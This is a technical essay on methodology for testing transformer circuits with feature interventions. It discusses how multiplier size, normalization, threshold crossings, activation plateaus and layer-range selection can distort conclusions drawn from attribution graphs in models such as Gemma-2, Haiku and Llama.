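Extending a constrained patch to more layers adds more of the feature's writes and also stops more MLPs from responding. Either change could strengthen the effect, so it is easy to confuse compensation with missing writes. To separate them, an experimenter can hold the MLP outputs in the extra layers at their original values without adding the feature's writes there. If the effect still grows, the MLPs in those layers had been compensating.

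### Replacing Texas with California

The Dallas experiment by Hanna and colleagues in Gemma-2 (2B) used overcompensation in both directions, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to 10 times their original value. By the formula above, these multipliers would be exactly right if the Texas features carried a fifth of the Texas signal and the California features carried a tenth of the California signal. The output probabilities can't confirm either fraction.

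"Austin" lost more probability than the rise in "Sacramento" alone can explain. If the intervention had only raised the "Sacramento" logit until that answer reached 30.3%, "Austin" would have kept its share relative to every other token and fallen from 44.1% to no lower than 30.7%. It fell to 8.7%, so it also declined relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Suppressing Texas is the natural explanation, but the California features may also have lowered "Austin" or raised other words. Running each edit separately would show how much each contributes.

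The result is good evidence that these features can redirect the answer, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the experimenters had put in. It is weaker evidence of how much the Texas features contributed to the original answer. Measuring that requires setting only those features to zero and observing the effect.

How the intervention produces "Sacramento" is also uncertain. Gemma-2 (2B) has 26 layers, numbered from 0, so the constrained patch on layers 16 to 21 lets only the last four MLP layers respond. These layers might combine "California" with "capital", as the proposed circuit requires. But the California features might also raise the "Sacramento" logit directly, and multiplying them by ten would multiply that direct effect by ten.

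Changing the question would help separate these possibilities. An experimenter could make the same edits on a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the model uses the California signal to answer the question, its output should move toward "Los Angeles", whereas a direct effect on the output would raise the probability of "Sacramento" again.

Lindsey and colleagues have more specific evidence from Haiku. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but hardly changed the Texas features. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. If strong inhibition simply confused the model, these interventions would be unlikely to produce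 such different results. Some of the changes inside the model follow automatically from constrained patching, which is one reason Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to the outputs.

They also swapped in features for places that aren't US states, and had to use larger injections to change the answer. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit already active on the prompt. An incomplete set of borrowed features would also require larger injections.

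### Suppressing Spanish

Hanna and colleagues used a smaller multiplier, −2, on the Spanish features when Gemma-2 switched to English partway through a Spanish sentence. This would exactly cancel the Spanish signal if the chosen features carried a third of it.

The switch from Spanish to English is evidence that these features help determine the output language. But Gemma-2 was trained mostly on English text, so it might also fall back on English after damage to any features that keep the text coherent. A fair comparison would apply a multiplier of −2 to unrelated features that are active on the same sentence, with edits of about the same size. If the model stays in Spanish, the Spanish features have a more specific role than keeping the text coherent.

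As another check, the experimenter could use a French sentence. The Spanish features should already be off there, so scaling them would probably do nothing. The experimenter would have to subtract the same vectors as on the Spanish prompt. If the model then switches to English, those vectors disrupt more than Spanish.

When a model writes several words, the first is the cleanest measure of an intervention's effect. Once the model has written an English word, that word itself makes further English more likely, so a long English continuation doesn't show that the features had a strong effect at every step.

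### Strengths in other studies

Other transcoder experiments have used a wide range of strengths:

| Study and model | Change | Layers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18L | Acronym word features × −1 | Range ending where the logit fell most | Features for the matching initials weakened |
| Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku | Features for a number ending in 6 × −1 | A constrained range | Answer to 36+59 changed from 95 to 98 |
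| Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku | "Dallas" features × a negative number | Constrained, up to a chosen layer | Other state capitals |
| Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku | "Synonym" features at 6 times a borrowed value | Constrained, up to a chosen layer | Swap began to work at about 4 times |
| Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 | Planning features × 0 | Each feature's own layer | Correct article less likely, mainly "an" |
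| Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 | Planning features × 5 | Each feature's own layer | Correct article more likely, mainly "an" |
| *DifFRACT*, FLUX.1[schnell] | Dog features × −60 | Each feature's own layer | Dog gone from 29 of 36 images |
| *DifFRACT*, FLUX.1[schnell] | "Red" and three other features × −80 | Each feature's own layer | Requested color in 82.1% of images |

Zeroing was enough for Hanna and Ameisen partly because they measured the probability of the correct article, which can change even when the model's answer doesn't. They were also testing a choice between two short words, a much smaller change than removing a dog from a picture.

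The image experiments are hard to explain by missing signal alone. A multiplier of −80 would exactly cancel the concept's signal only if the edited features carried about 1.2% of it. Either the transcoder had spread the concept over a very large number of features, or the edit went far beyond removing the concept.

Strong positive steering can also make a model skip the step being tested. When Hanna and Ameisen steered on planning features, the models often produced the planned word, such as "accountant", but seldom the article that should come before it. The features clearly promoted the word, but that alone would not have shown that they help the model choose between "a" and "an".

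These strengths are also not a fair sample of what researchers tried. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and that the cases they present are successes. The table is therefore little help in estimating how often a strong intervention fails.

Their experiment on rhyming poetry includes a control for intervention strength that would be easy to use elsewhere. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active on the line break before the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme there. The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature at the line break, then repeated the intervention at other tokens. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

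## How large multipliers take a model outside its normal range

An attribution graph treats the normalization divisors as constants and omits every feature that was inactive on the prompt. Both simplifications are fairly safe for a small edit. A large edit changes the divisors and activates features that the graph doesn't contain, so a growing share of the observed effect comes from outside the proposed circuit.

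### Normalization shrinks everything else

Suppose the residual stream at one position has a norm (its length as a vector) of 100, and one feature contributes a vector of length 5 at right angles to the rest. Multiplying the feature by $M$ changes its contribution to $5M$, and by Pythagoras the norm becomes

$$\sqrt{100^2 + (M^2 - 1)\,5^2}$$

Normalization then shrinks every other signal by the ratio of the old norm to the new one:

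| Multiplier | Feature's contribution | Norm of the stream | What remains of every other signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.9 | 100.1% |
| −1 | −5 | 100 | 100% |
| −4 | −20 | 101.9 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 50 | 111.7 | 89.5% |
| −20 | −100 | 141.3 | 70.8% |
| 100 | 500 | 509.9 | 19.6% |

At $M = 10$ all other signals shrink by about 10%, and at $M = 100$ by about 80%. This pushes some features below their activation thresholds, regardless of what they represent. For example, a feature with no bias, a threshold of 1.2 and an original pre-activation of 1.3 is already off at $M = 10$. With an original pre-activation of 3, it would stay on until about $M = 46$.

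For a single small feature, the multipliers used in most language-model experiments do little harm in this way. A CLT feature causes problems at smaller multipliers because its writes add up across the patched layers. If it writes a vector of length 5 in the same direction at each of five layers, and the norm is still 100, it contributes 25 by the end of the range. A multiplier of 10 then shrinks the other signals by 63%. The writes of a supernode's members also add up when they point in similar directions.

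Normalization limits how large the edited feature's signal can get. The signal makes up 0.45 of the normalized stream's length at $M = 10$ and 0.98 at $M = 100$, so raising the multiplier tenfold little more than doubles the signal while shrinking everything else by almost four-fifths. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. When they pushed activations along straight lines to very large norms, the layers eventually added nearly the same vector however much further the activations were pushed, and the team switched to circular paths that keep the norm constant.

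Shrinkage also affects the final logits. On the Michael Jordan prompt, 18L gives "basketball" about ten times the probability of "golf". If an edit shrinks the other signals to 19.6% of their original size at the last normalization step, and has no direct effect on either word, that ratio falls to about 1.6. "Basketball" would therefore lose most of its lead even if the edited feature were unrelated to sport.

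### Interference between unrelated features

A transcoder has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Ameisen and colleagues measure the overlap with virtual weights. The virtual weight from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$V_{st} = \left(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} W_{\text{enc},t}$$

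A virtual weight is the part of an edge's weight that comes through the residual stream without going through attention, and it is the same on every prompt. Almost every pair of features has some virtual weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "interference" for weights that have no effect on ordinary text.

In 18L, many of the strongest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature connected it to features with no clear relation to games. After the researchers rescaled each weight by how strongly the two features tend to be active together, many more of the top connections made sense. Two sensible connections from the original list, to another "say a game name" feature and to an ultimate frisbee feature, stayed near the top.

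The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 features from the pruned graphs of addition prompts, using about 150 million tokens of text to see which pairs were ever active together. Most of the smallest weights connected pairs that were never active together. Surprisingly, so did a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. The researchers treat this as suggestive rather than conclusive, since a larger sample of text might show these pairs active together. Large negative weights are harder to interpret, because a feature that strongly suppresses another will never be active alongside it.

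A large edit can give an interference weight an effect it doesn't have on ordinary text. If a source has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of −0.1 to an unrelated feature, it normally contributes −0.4 to that feature's pre-activation. If the unrelated feature has a pre-activation of −0.8 and a threshold of 1, negating the source raises the pre-activation to 0, and the feature stays off. Multiplying the source by −4 instead raises the pre-activation to 1.2, and the feature switches on.

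An experimenter can calculate the virtual weights before running anything and use them to list the features that an edit is likely to switch on. The list is only a guide to the underlying model, because the model's neurons overlap differently from the transcoder's features.

### How quickly inactive features switch on

The number of features that an edit switches on can grow very fast. In a stream with 2,500 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2500}$, or 0.02, in one direction or the other. Take a million inactive features with random encoder directions of length 1, each needing another 2 to reach its threshold. An edit of length 25 moves their pre-activations up or down by about 0.5, so only the rare feature that happens to be unusually well aligned gets the 2 it needs. For a source that contributes a vector of length 5, a normal distribution gives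 these counts:

| Multiplier | Length of the edit | Typical push | Features switched on, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −4 | 25 | 0.5 | about 30 |
| −6 | 35 | 0.7 | about 2,100 |
| −10 | 55 | 1.1 | about 35,000 |

For comparison, the largest CLT for 18L averages 88 active features per token. The calculation ignores normalization and assumes random encoder directions, which real ones aren't. Training probably keeps many features further apart than chance would, while features related to the source will be closer to it and switch on at smaller edits. But how steeply the number of new features rises doesn't depend much on these details. Going from $M = -4$ to $M = -10$ roughly doubles the size of the edit and multiplies the number of new features by about a thousand.

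Most of these crossings may have little effect on the output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved activations gradually from those of one prompt to those of another. Hundreds or thousands of gating units changed sign along the way, but the output typically changed sharply only once. A long list of newly active features is therefore a reason to check whether any of them changed the output.

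Features that were not edited sometimes respond in an organised way. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied 146 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B went off topic, interrupted itself with a phrase like "Wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject. Sparse-autoencoder features associated with self-correction were elevated throughout the off-topic stretch, before the correction began. A second group, associated with backtracking, stayed low until the interruption and peaked just after it. These features may have responded to the off-topic words the model had already written instead of to the altered activations. Measuring only the next token avoids this ambiguity.

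### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Janiak and colleagues use the term "stable regions" for areas in which the output hardly changes. They found none in randomly initialized models, and the boundaries of the regions grew sharper with training and in larger models. Other researchers call these regions activation plateaus.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, tested GPT-2 Large on pairs of texts that differ only in the last token. They moved the early activations at that token in small steps from one text's values to the other's, and measured how similar the resulting logits were to those of each text. For some pairs, the output changed at a fairly steady rate. For others, it stayed close to the first text's output, switched rapidly, and then stayed close to the second's. These plateaus were flatter and the switch was sharper when there were more layers between the edit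 and the measurement.

Freezing only the attention outputs made little difference to the plateaus, but freezing only the MLP outputs removed them entirely. A version of the model without its usual normalization still had plateaus.

Constrained patching also fixes MLP outputs, so that finding implies that no plateau can arise inside the patched range. After the range, the sharpness of the response should depend on how many MLP layers are left. For the same feature, the output may barely change at small multipliers and then change abruptly if the range ends early, but follow a smoother curve if it ends late. An abrupt change supports the graph only if it occurs at about the multiplier where, according to the graph, an intermediate feature switches off.

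Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in models from six families. They rotated the residual stream toward a chosen direction without changing its norm, which rules out a change in norm at the edited layer as the cause, and measured the change near the end of the model. For a pair of directions, they fitted the boundary of the plateau with

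$$\left(\frac{x_1}{b_1}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{x_2}{b_2}\right)^{p} = 1$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of each direction in the edit, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the amounts that break the plateau alone. If only the overall size of an edit matters, relative to each direction's own sensitivity, then $p = 2$. A higher $p$ means that the model reacts more readily to each direction on its own than to a blend.

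Directions from contrasting pairs of prompts (such as "He ran home" and "She ran home") had a median $p$ of 2.30, compared with 2.19 for sparse-autoencoder features and 2.02 for random directions. The most important control, differences between randomly paired activations, also had a median of 2.02. These differences share the statistics of the contrastive directions but not their meaning. *Interim research report* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) presented an earlier result of this kind without such a control, and one author later expressed less confidence in that result for a similar reason.

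An edit along a single feature direction has slightly more effect than an equally long edit that blends features. With $p = 2.3$, an even blend of two equally sensitive directions must be about 5% longer than an edit along either one to have the same effect. Individual directions differ far more, and by one measure the most responsive had about 70 times the effect of the least responsive. So two edits of the same length may differ in strength, even when both use meaningful directions.

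Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think their result is a sign of error correction, in which a model damps the small accidental overlaps between features and lets real signals through. They also say that plateaus may come from general robustness learned in training, or from a tendency to pull unusual states back toward ordinary ones. Under any of the three explanations, small edits would have less effect than a linear prediction implies.

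Robustness may also depend on the starting point. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations out of sparse-autoencoder features and found that these lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. If heavily edited activations resemble these artificial ones, a first edit that takes a model off-distribution also leaves it less robust to further disturbance. Giglemiani and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Lindsey that removing a sparse-autoencoder feature affected a model's performance much more than doubling it did, although the two edits have the same length.

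### When the probabilities stop moving

Output probabilities also have flat stretches that come from converting logits to probabilities, not from the model's internal state. If 18L's "basketball" logit falls by 2.5 and the other logits stay fixed, its probability drops from 65.3% to 13%. A fall of 4 leaves 3.3%, 5.5 leaves 0.8%, and 8.5 leaves 0.04%. On a plot of probability, nearly all of the drop appears by the second step, although the logit has moved less than half the distance. A researcher might conclude that the stronger edits do no more than the weaker ones, when they are disturbing the model much more.

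When a model starts out very confident in an answer, a steady fall in the logit can look like a plateau with a sudden edge if it is measured as a probability. Starting from 99.9%, a fall of 4 in the logit lowers the probability only to 94.8%, and another fall of 4 lowers it to 25%. The plateau studies avoid this problem by measuring logits or late activations, and a test with several multipliers should do the same.

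### How strong an edit has to be

Several studies have systematically varied the strength of an edit. They mostly add sparse-autoencoder directions to one layer's residual stream, with a coefficient that doesn't depend on the feature's activation on the prompt.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried eight positive coefficients from 0.25 to 20 for each feature. They recorded the smallest one that changed the frequency of a target behaviour by ten percentage points on 100 prompts:

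| Model and layer | Features tested | Never reached the target | Mean coefficient among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (2B), layer 20 | 100 | 12% | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2 (2B), layer 22 | 100 | 27% | 3.84 |
| Gemma-2 (9B), layer 20 | 75 | 3% | 4.25 |
| Gemma-2 (9B), layer 36 | 100 | 46% | 4.83 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B), layer 15 | 300 | 0% | 6.11 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B), layer 23 | 300 | 0% | 6.71 |

In the first row, most of the features that worked needed a multiplier of 2, 3 or 5, and at least one needed 10. The researchers had selected features for their relevance to the behaviour, so a random sample would probably vary more. In both Gemma models, a larger share of features failed at the deeper layer. This is consistent with a fixed edit mattering less as the norm of the residual stream grows, but there are also fewer layers left to respond to the edit.

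Text quality broke down within the same range of coefficients. At layer 20, Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of their results because the output had collapsed, meaning it had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or had an extremely low probability under the unedited model. At layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model, collapse was so widespread that they left that layer out of their main analysis.

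Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered Llama-3.1 (8B) toward one of seven types of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Another language model judged whether each output was of the intended type and scored its fluency from 0 to 5. Stronger steering produced the intended type more often, but for most types fluency stayed steady at first and then fell. For questions about causes and evidence, it began to fall at smaller coefficients than for the other types. No single coefficient suited all seven types, although the model, layer and method were the same. Morise warns that coefficients don't transfer between models. The tests on Gemma-2 (9B) used coefficients from −180 to 300, largely because its sparse autoencoder has a different scale.

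The right strength even varies from token to token. Finlayson and colleagues pushed English text toward Chinese by adding the difference between the average Chinese and average English activation at layer 16 of Llama-3.1 (8B). Along this direction they found two basins, areas where the following layers bring nearby activations closer together, one for each language. In their view, steering moves an activation from one basin to another and fails when it falls short or overshoots. They tested this by choosing the strength separately for each token, so that the edited activation landed at the low point of the next basin:

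| Choice of strength | Chinese next token, Wikipedia text | Chinese next token, general web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Chosen from the basins | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best for each token in hindsight | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The improvement over a well-tuned fixed strength is modest, so basins explain only part of the variation. Still, the results suggest that a large edit may put the model in a different but ordinary state.

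For CLTs, the most direct evidence comes from the acronym experiments of Ameisen and colleagues. Multiplying the "say _A" supernode by −1 had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit, and it took −5 to produce a clear one. They give two partial explanations, both visible in the graph: "say _A" contains one feature while "say D_" contains six, and "say _A" acts on the logit through another supernode.

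The coefficients in the sparse-autoencoder studies can't be converted into multipliers for a CLT because they don't account for the feature's activation on the prompt. But normalization, threshold crossing and plateaus depend on the state of the residual stream, whatever the source of the edit, so researchers who use CLTs should expect the strength needed to vary from feature to feature, and side effects to begin before every feature has responded. They are also less likely to notice the damage, because circuit tests usually check only the next token. A model can produce one sensible word and then become incoherent, so it is worth letting it continue for a sentence or two.

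### Training a transcoder under intervention

Transcoders normally learn only from unedited activations. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR* (supervised transcoder replacement), trained one while edits were being made to it. Their transcoder replaces the MLP in a single layer, and its training objective has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}^{\text{on}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{protect}}^{\text{on}} + \mathcal{L}^{\text{off}}$$

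The first term rewards the intended change in behaviour while steering is on. Under the same steering, the second term penalizes departures from the original model's outputs on prompts where behaviour should not change. The third term keeps the model close to the original when steering is off. The researchers then freeze the transcoder and fit a new steering vector to its features.

In one test, researchers steered models toward accepting correction and measured whether this made them comply with harmful requests more often. With an ordinary steering vector, Gemma-3 (4B) complied with 42.5% of harmful requests from held-out datasets. With the retrained transcoder, it complied with 14.4%, and the intended effect changed little. For Gemma-3 (12B), compliance fell from 35.0% to 12.9%. Both comparisons used the same nominal strength, so side effects depend on how the surrounding computation responds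 as well as on the size of the edit.

One technical choice is relevant to circuit tests. In the Gemma models, which use JumpReLU, Yu and colleagues cut edited activations off at zero:

$$z' = \max(z + \alpha v,\; 0)$$

Feature values therefore cannot be negative, and an edit that tries to subtract more than a feature's whole activation only sets that activation to zero. Applying the same rule in a circuit test would rule out negative multipliers, and so any attempt to compensate for signal that the chosen features miss.

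STR doesn't make a transcoder a better guide to the original model. The transcoder's output replaces the MLP's, and the missing error isn't added back, so the result is a different model trained to have fewer side effects. A transcoder for testing circuits should reproduce the original model's response to an edit, including the side effects. Olah aimed for this by penalizing differences in response to small changes, but he tried it only in a toy model.

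### Whether an unnatural state invalidates the test

A causal test has to change something, so it always departs from the original run. The dispute is over how much an experimenter can learn about the model's normal workings from a state it would never normally enter. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They refer to work by Lindsey and colleagues, and say that some of the experiments in it multiply feature values by up to 15.

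Even without a large multiplier, an intervention can take a model outside its normal range by combining natural values that don't occur together. For example, suppose all natural activations of some kind lie within a circle of radius $r$ centred at the origin, including one at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, about $1.41r$ from the centre. Setting the California features to their value from the Oakland prompt, without any scaling, could likewise create an unnatural state on the Dallas prompt. Grant and colleagues compared edited and natural activations for three widely used methods, including reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, and found a measurable shift each time.

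They consider such a shift harmless if the rest of the computation ignores it. For example, a later layer may respond only to the sign of some quantity, so an unusually large value with the right sign makes no difference. Similarly, if a weaker edit has already switched off a transcoder feature, a stronger one has no further effect on that feature.

A shift is harmful if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three ReLU units, which assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. There are two natural inputs of class A and two of class B. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to each B input, a standard way to turn one class into the other:

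| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both edited inputs as A. The first edit works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates, so its success is no evidence of how the network recognises a real A.

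One proposed safeguard is to move an edited activation to the nearest point between natural examples of the intended class. In this network, that removes the misleading result, but it also removes the second result, which used a unit that natural A inputs use. In both cases, the nearest point is the average of the two A inputs. The network's weights give that average a total of zero, so it isn't an A either. A point between natural examples is therefore not necessarily natural. The paper's other suggestion, to check which units the edit switches on, separates the two cases correctly.

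Some effects of an edit appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, a further input from the context can push the answer to a third class, C. Without the edit, this input must be above 1 to produce C. After the edit on the first B input, it only needs to be above 0.75. When the context input is 0.5, the edit appears only to switch the answer from B to A, but at 0.9 the same edit produces C. An experimenter who tested only the first context would miss this effect. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend trying several and reporting how far the edited activations are from natural ones.

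They also tested a training penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the shift without making the interventions less accurate, and in synthetic tasks it helped the interventions generalize to new cases. They concede that a smaller shift doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway, and that they have no general rule for identifying harmful cases.

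The work on basins gives some reason to worry less. Finlayson and colleagues compared natural activations with artificial ones that had the same mean and covariance. At many layers the artificial activations shrank in norm, while natural ones nearly always grow. At the best layers this difference separated the two kinds almost perfectly, so it could provide a check on edited activations that needs little compute. As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth became steadily more like that of natural ones. If models correct unusual states in this way, processing may soon become normal after a moderately unnatural edit. But the graph doesn't include this correction, which may not return the model to the state the experimenter intended.

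The California features can make Gemma-2 answer "Sacramento", but they may do so through a pathway that is normally dormant, which matters for some claims more than others. To check for this, an experimenter could find the features that are active after the swap but off on both the Dallas and Oakland prompts, then hold them at zero. If the model still answers "Sacramento", the answer didn't depend on those features; otherwise, the swap worked through features that neither natural prompt activates.

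## How the choice of intervention changes the verdict on a graph

On 18L's acronym prompt, the graph traces each letter of "DAG" to a word. "Digital" activates a "say D_" supernode, and "Analytics" activates "say _A". Both lead to "say DA_", which raises the DAG logit. When Ameisen and colleagues negated "say _A", the logit barely moved, but when they multiplied it by −5, the logit moved visibly. Two experimenters testing the same feature on the same prompt and model could therefore disagree about whether the model uses "say _A" because they chose different multipliers.

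### What the graph predicts for "say _A"

A weak effect at $M = -1$ counts against the graph only if the graph predicts a strong effect. Here there is reason to expect a weak effect, because "say _A" acts on the logit indirectly and has only one feature, while "say D_" has six.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "say DA_" is one feature with a pre-activation of 5 and a threshold of 1. It receives 3 from "say D_", 0.5 from "say _A" and 1.5 from elsewhere, and it adds 0.8 to the DAG logit for each unit of its activation. DAG starts with a probability of 80% and the runner-up with 11%. If no other logit changes, the graph predicts the following:

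| Intervention | Activation of "say DA_" | DAG logit | DAG probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 80% | DAG |
| "say _A" × 0 | 4.5 | −0.4 | 73% | DAG |
| "say _A" × −1 | 4 | −0.8 | 64% | DAG |
| "say _A" × −5 | 2 | −2.4 | 27% | Changes |
| "say D_" × 0 | 2 | −2.4 | 27% | Changes |
| "say D_" × −1 | 0 | −4 | 7% | Changes |

Multiplying "say _A" by −5 reduces "say DA_" as much as zeroing "say D_" does, so in this example the large multiplier only makes up for the small size of the "say _A" supernode. The outcome measure matters as much as the strength. At $M = -1$ the logit changes by exactly the predicted amount, but an experimenter who counts only changed answers would record a failure.

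Going from −1 to −5 increases the amount removed from two units to six. The logit should therefore fall about three times as far, provided "say DA_" stays on. This ratio helps to separate several readings of the result:

| Logit at −1 | Logit at −5 | Likely reading | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −2.4 | The graph has the effect about right | Hold "say DA_" at its original activation, which should remove the effect |
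| −0.3 | −0.9 | The graph overstates the effect, or the model compensates | Freeze later features that could compensate |
| −0.3 | −4 | The large edit works through something outside the graph | Hold newly active features at zero |
| −3.5 | −4 | The graph understates the effect, and "say DA_" is almost off at −1 | Measure "say DA_" at both strengths |

Ameisen and colleagues describe a minor effect at −1 and a visible one at −5, which could fit any of the first three rows. Even a perfect match with the top row would be weak evidence for the graph if an equally large edit to an unrelated feature lowered the logit just as much.

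### The same problem in earlier circuits

Circuit researchers encountered this problem before attribution graphs existed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), by Miller and colleagues, re-examined a well-known circuit for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Researchers usually score such a circuit by removing everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains.

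The circuit's score changed depending on whether the researchers removed whole components or only the connections between them, and on what they put in place of the removed parts. Using activations from another prompt gave lower scores than using an average over many prompts, but the difference was statistically significant only when they removed whole components. Averaging over more prompts raised the score. Some versions of the method gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The researchers concluded that the people who originally found the circuit might have found a different one, and so a different algorithm, if they had used another method.

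Ameisen and colleagues cite this work. Their own tests use constrained patching, which avoids part of the problem. It edits the chosen features and leaves the rest of the model in place, so researchers don't have to choose a replacement for everything else. They still have to make other choices, such as the multiplier and the layer range. Later studies have responded mainly by running comparison edits and fixing the settings in advance.

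### Other choices that tilt a result

Adding features to a supernode can weaken a result as well as strengthen it. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran 44,596 interventions on CLT features in Gemma-2 (2B). They had a language model write short probe prompts about each concept, then automatically grouped features by their responses to these prompts. To test the groups, they tried to change the answer to prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by suppressing the features for one city, state and capital and adding those for another. A swap succeeded if the new capital appeared in the model's continuation.

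When swaps included only the state and capital features, 43.6% succeeded. Adding the city features lowered this to 31.5%. On prompts about who wrote a book, adding character features to the book and author features lowered success from 66.7% to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that city and character features encode the model's input, while the others encode what its output should be.

A stronger edit can also turn a success into a failure. The default edit added 20 times the original contribution of each new feature. At that strength, the output of some swaps toward Oklahoma City began with garbled programming code. Lowering the strength to 5 made 37 of 42 swaps that had failed succeed.

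The patching method can reverse the verdict on a graph even at the same intervention strength. In the invented example above, suppose the patched range covers "say DA_" and all its outputs. Negating "say _A" then leaves the logit unchanged under constrained patching, but lowers it by about 0.8 under iterative patching, even if the model's own MLPs would not have responded.

The verdict also depends on how the intervention treats attention. Birardi and Paulo let attention change, although their graphs assume it is frozen. This makes a success more informative but a failure harder to interpret.

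Experimenters also choose where in the text to intervene. Xie and Al-Moubayed ranked sparse-autoencoder features in several ways and compared the rankings with the measured effects of steering those features. In one set of comparisons, the relationship between the rankings and the size of the effects was statistically significant when the researchers steered only the last token, but not when they steered every token.

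Their results also depended on whether they scored the size of an effect or its direction. SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their signed values. For the weights of a linear classifier, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.41. So SHAP was better at finding features with large effects, while the classifier weights were better at predicting the direction of the effects. Three of the attribution methods agreed with one another much more closely (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement with another attribution method is weak evidence for a graph.

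Multiple-choice scores and free text can also lead to opposite conclusions. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested published steering vectors on two Llama-2 models. The refusal vector strongly raised the score of the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, but the models did not refuse more in open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector did not raise the multiple-choice score, but it made the open-ended answers more sycophantic. Circuit tests usually measure a single next token, so their results can also differ from what happens in free text.

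### Reporting the layer range with the largest effect

For each supernode in the acronym case, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end layer at which suppressing the supernode lowered the logit most. They disclose this choice in the case itself and in their limitations. A reasonable argument for it is that a real effect should peak somewhere between the shortest and longest ranges.

But the same rule also makes irrelevant features look relevant. Suppose such a feature's effect on the logit varies randomly around zero and is independent across five of the ranges. The chance that at least one of the five lowers the logit is 31/32, or 97%. Nearly every irrelevant feature would then appear to support DAG, and the largest fall would average about 1.2 standard deviations.

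The rule also allows more end layers for some supernodes than for others. In 18L, a feature that reads at layer 1 has 17 possible end layers, while one that reads at layer 13 has five. There are therefore more chances to find a large effect for the "Analytics" features than for the "say" features. When the best results for two supernodes are compared, they may also come from different layer ranges.

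The work of Birardi and Paulo gives an idea of how much selection can add. These are their success rates for the 2,450 swaps between US state capitals:

| Settings | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| City, state and capital features, default strength | 31.4% |
| State and capital features for every pair, default strength | 43.6% |
| Best of seven combinations for each pair, default strength | 69.8% |
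| Best combination and best strength found for each pair | 72.8% |

The last figure measures how often at least one combination works when the experimenter can choose it after seeing all the results. For a new pair of states, 43.6% is a better estimate, though slightly high, because the researchers chose the best combination using the same data.

An experimenter can avoid this bias by publishing the result for every range, as Ameisen and colleagues did for the Analytics features. They can also take the range from the graph. For example, if the next features on the route first read at layer 13, the range should end at layer 12. Or they can choose the range on some prompts and report the effect on others. If they report the best range, they should run the same search for every comparison feature.

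### A specific prediction in the addition circuit

Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=" has one route for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate lookup features for that pair of digits, which in turn activate features for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues negated each supernode and compared the results with this structure.

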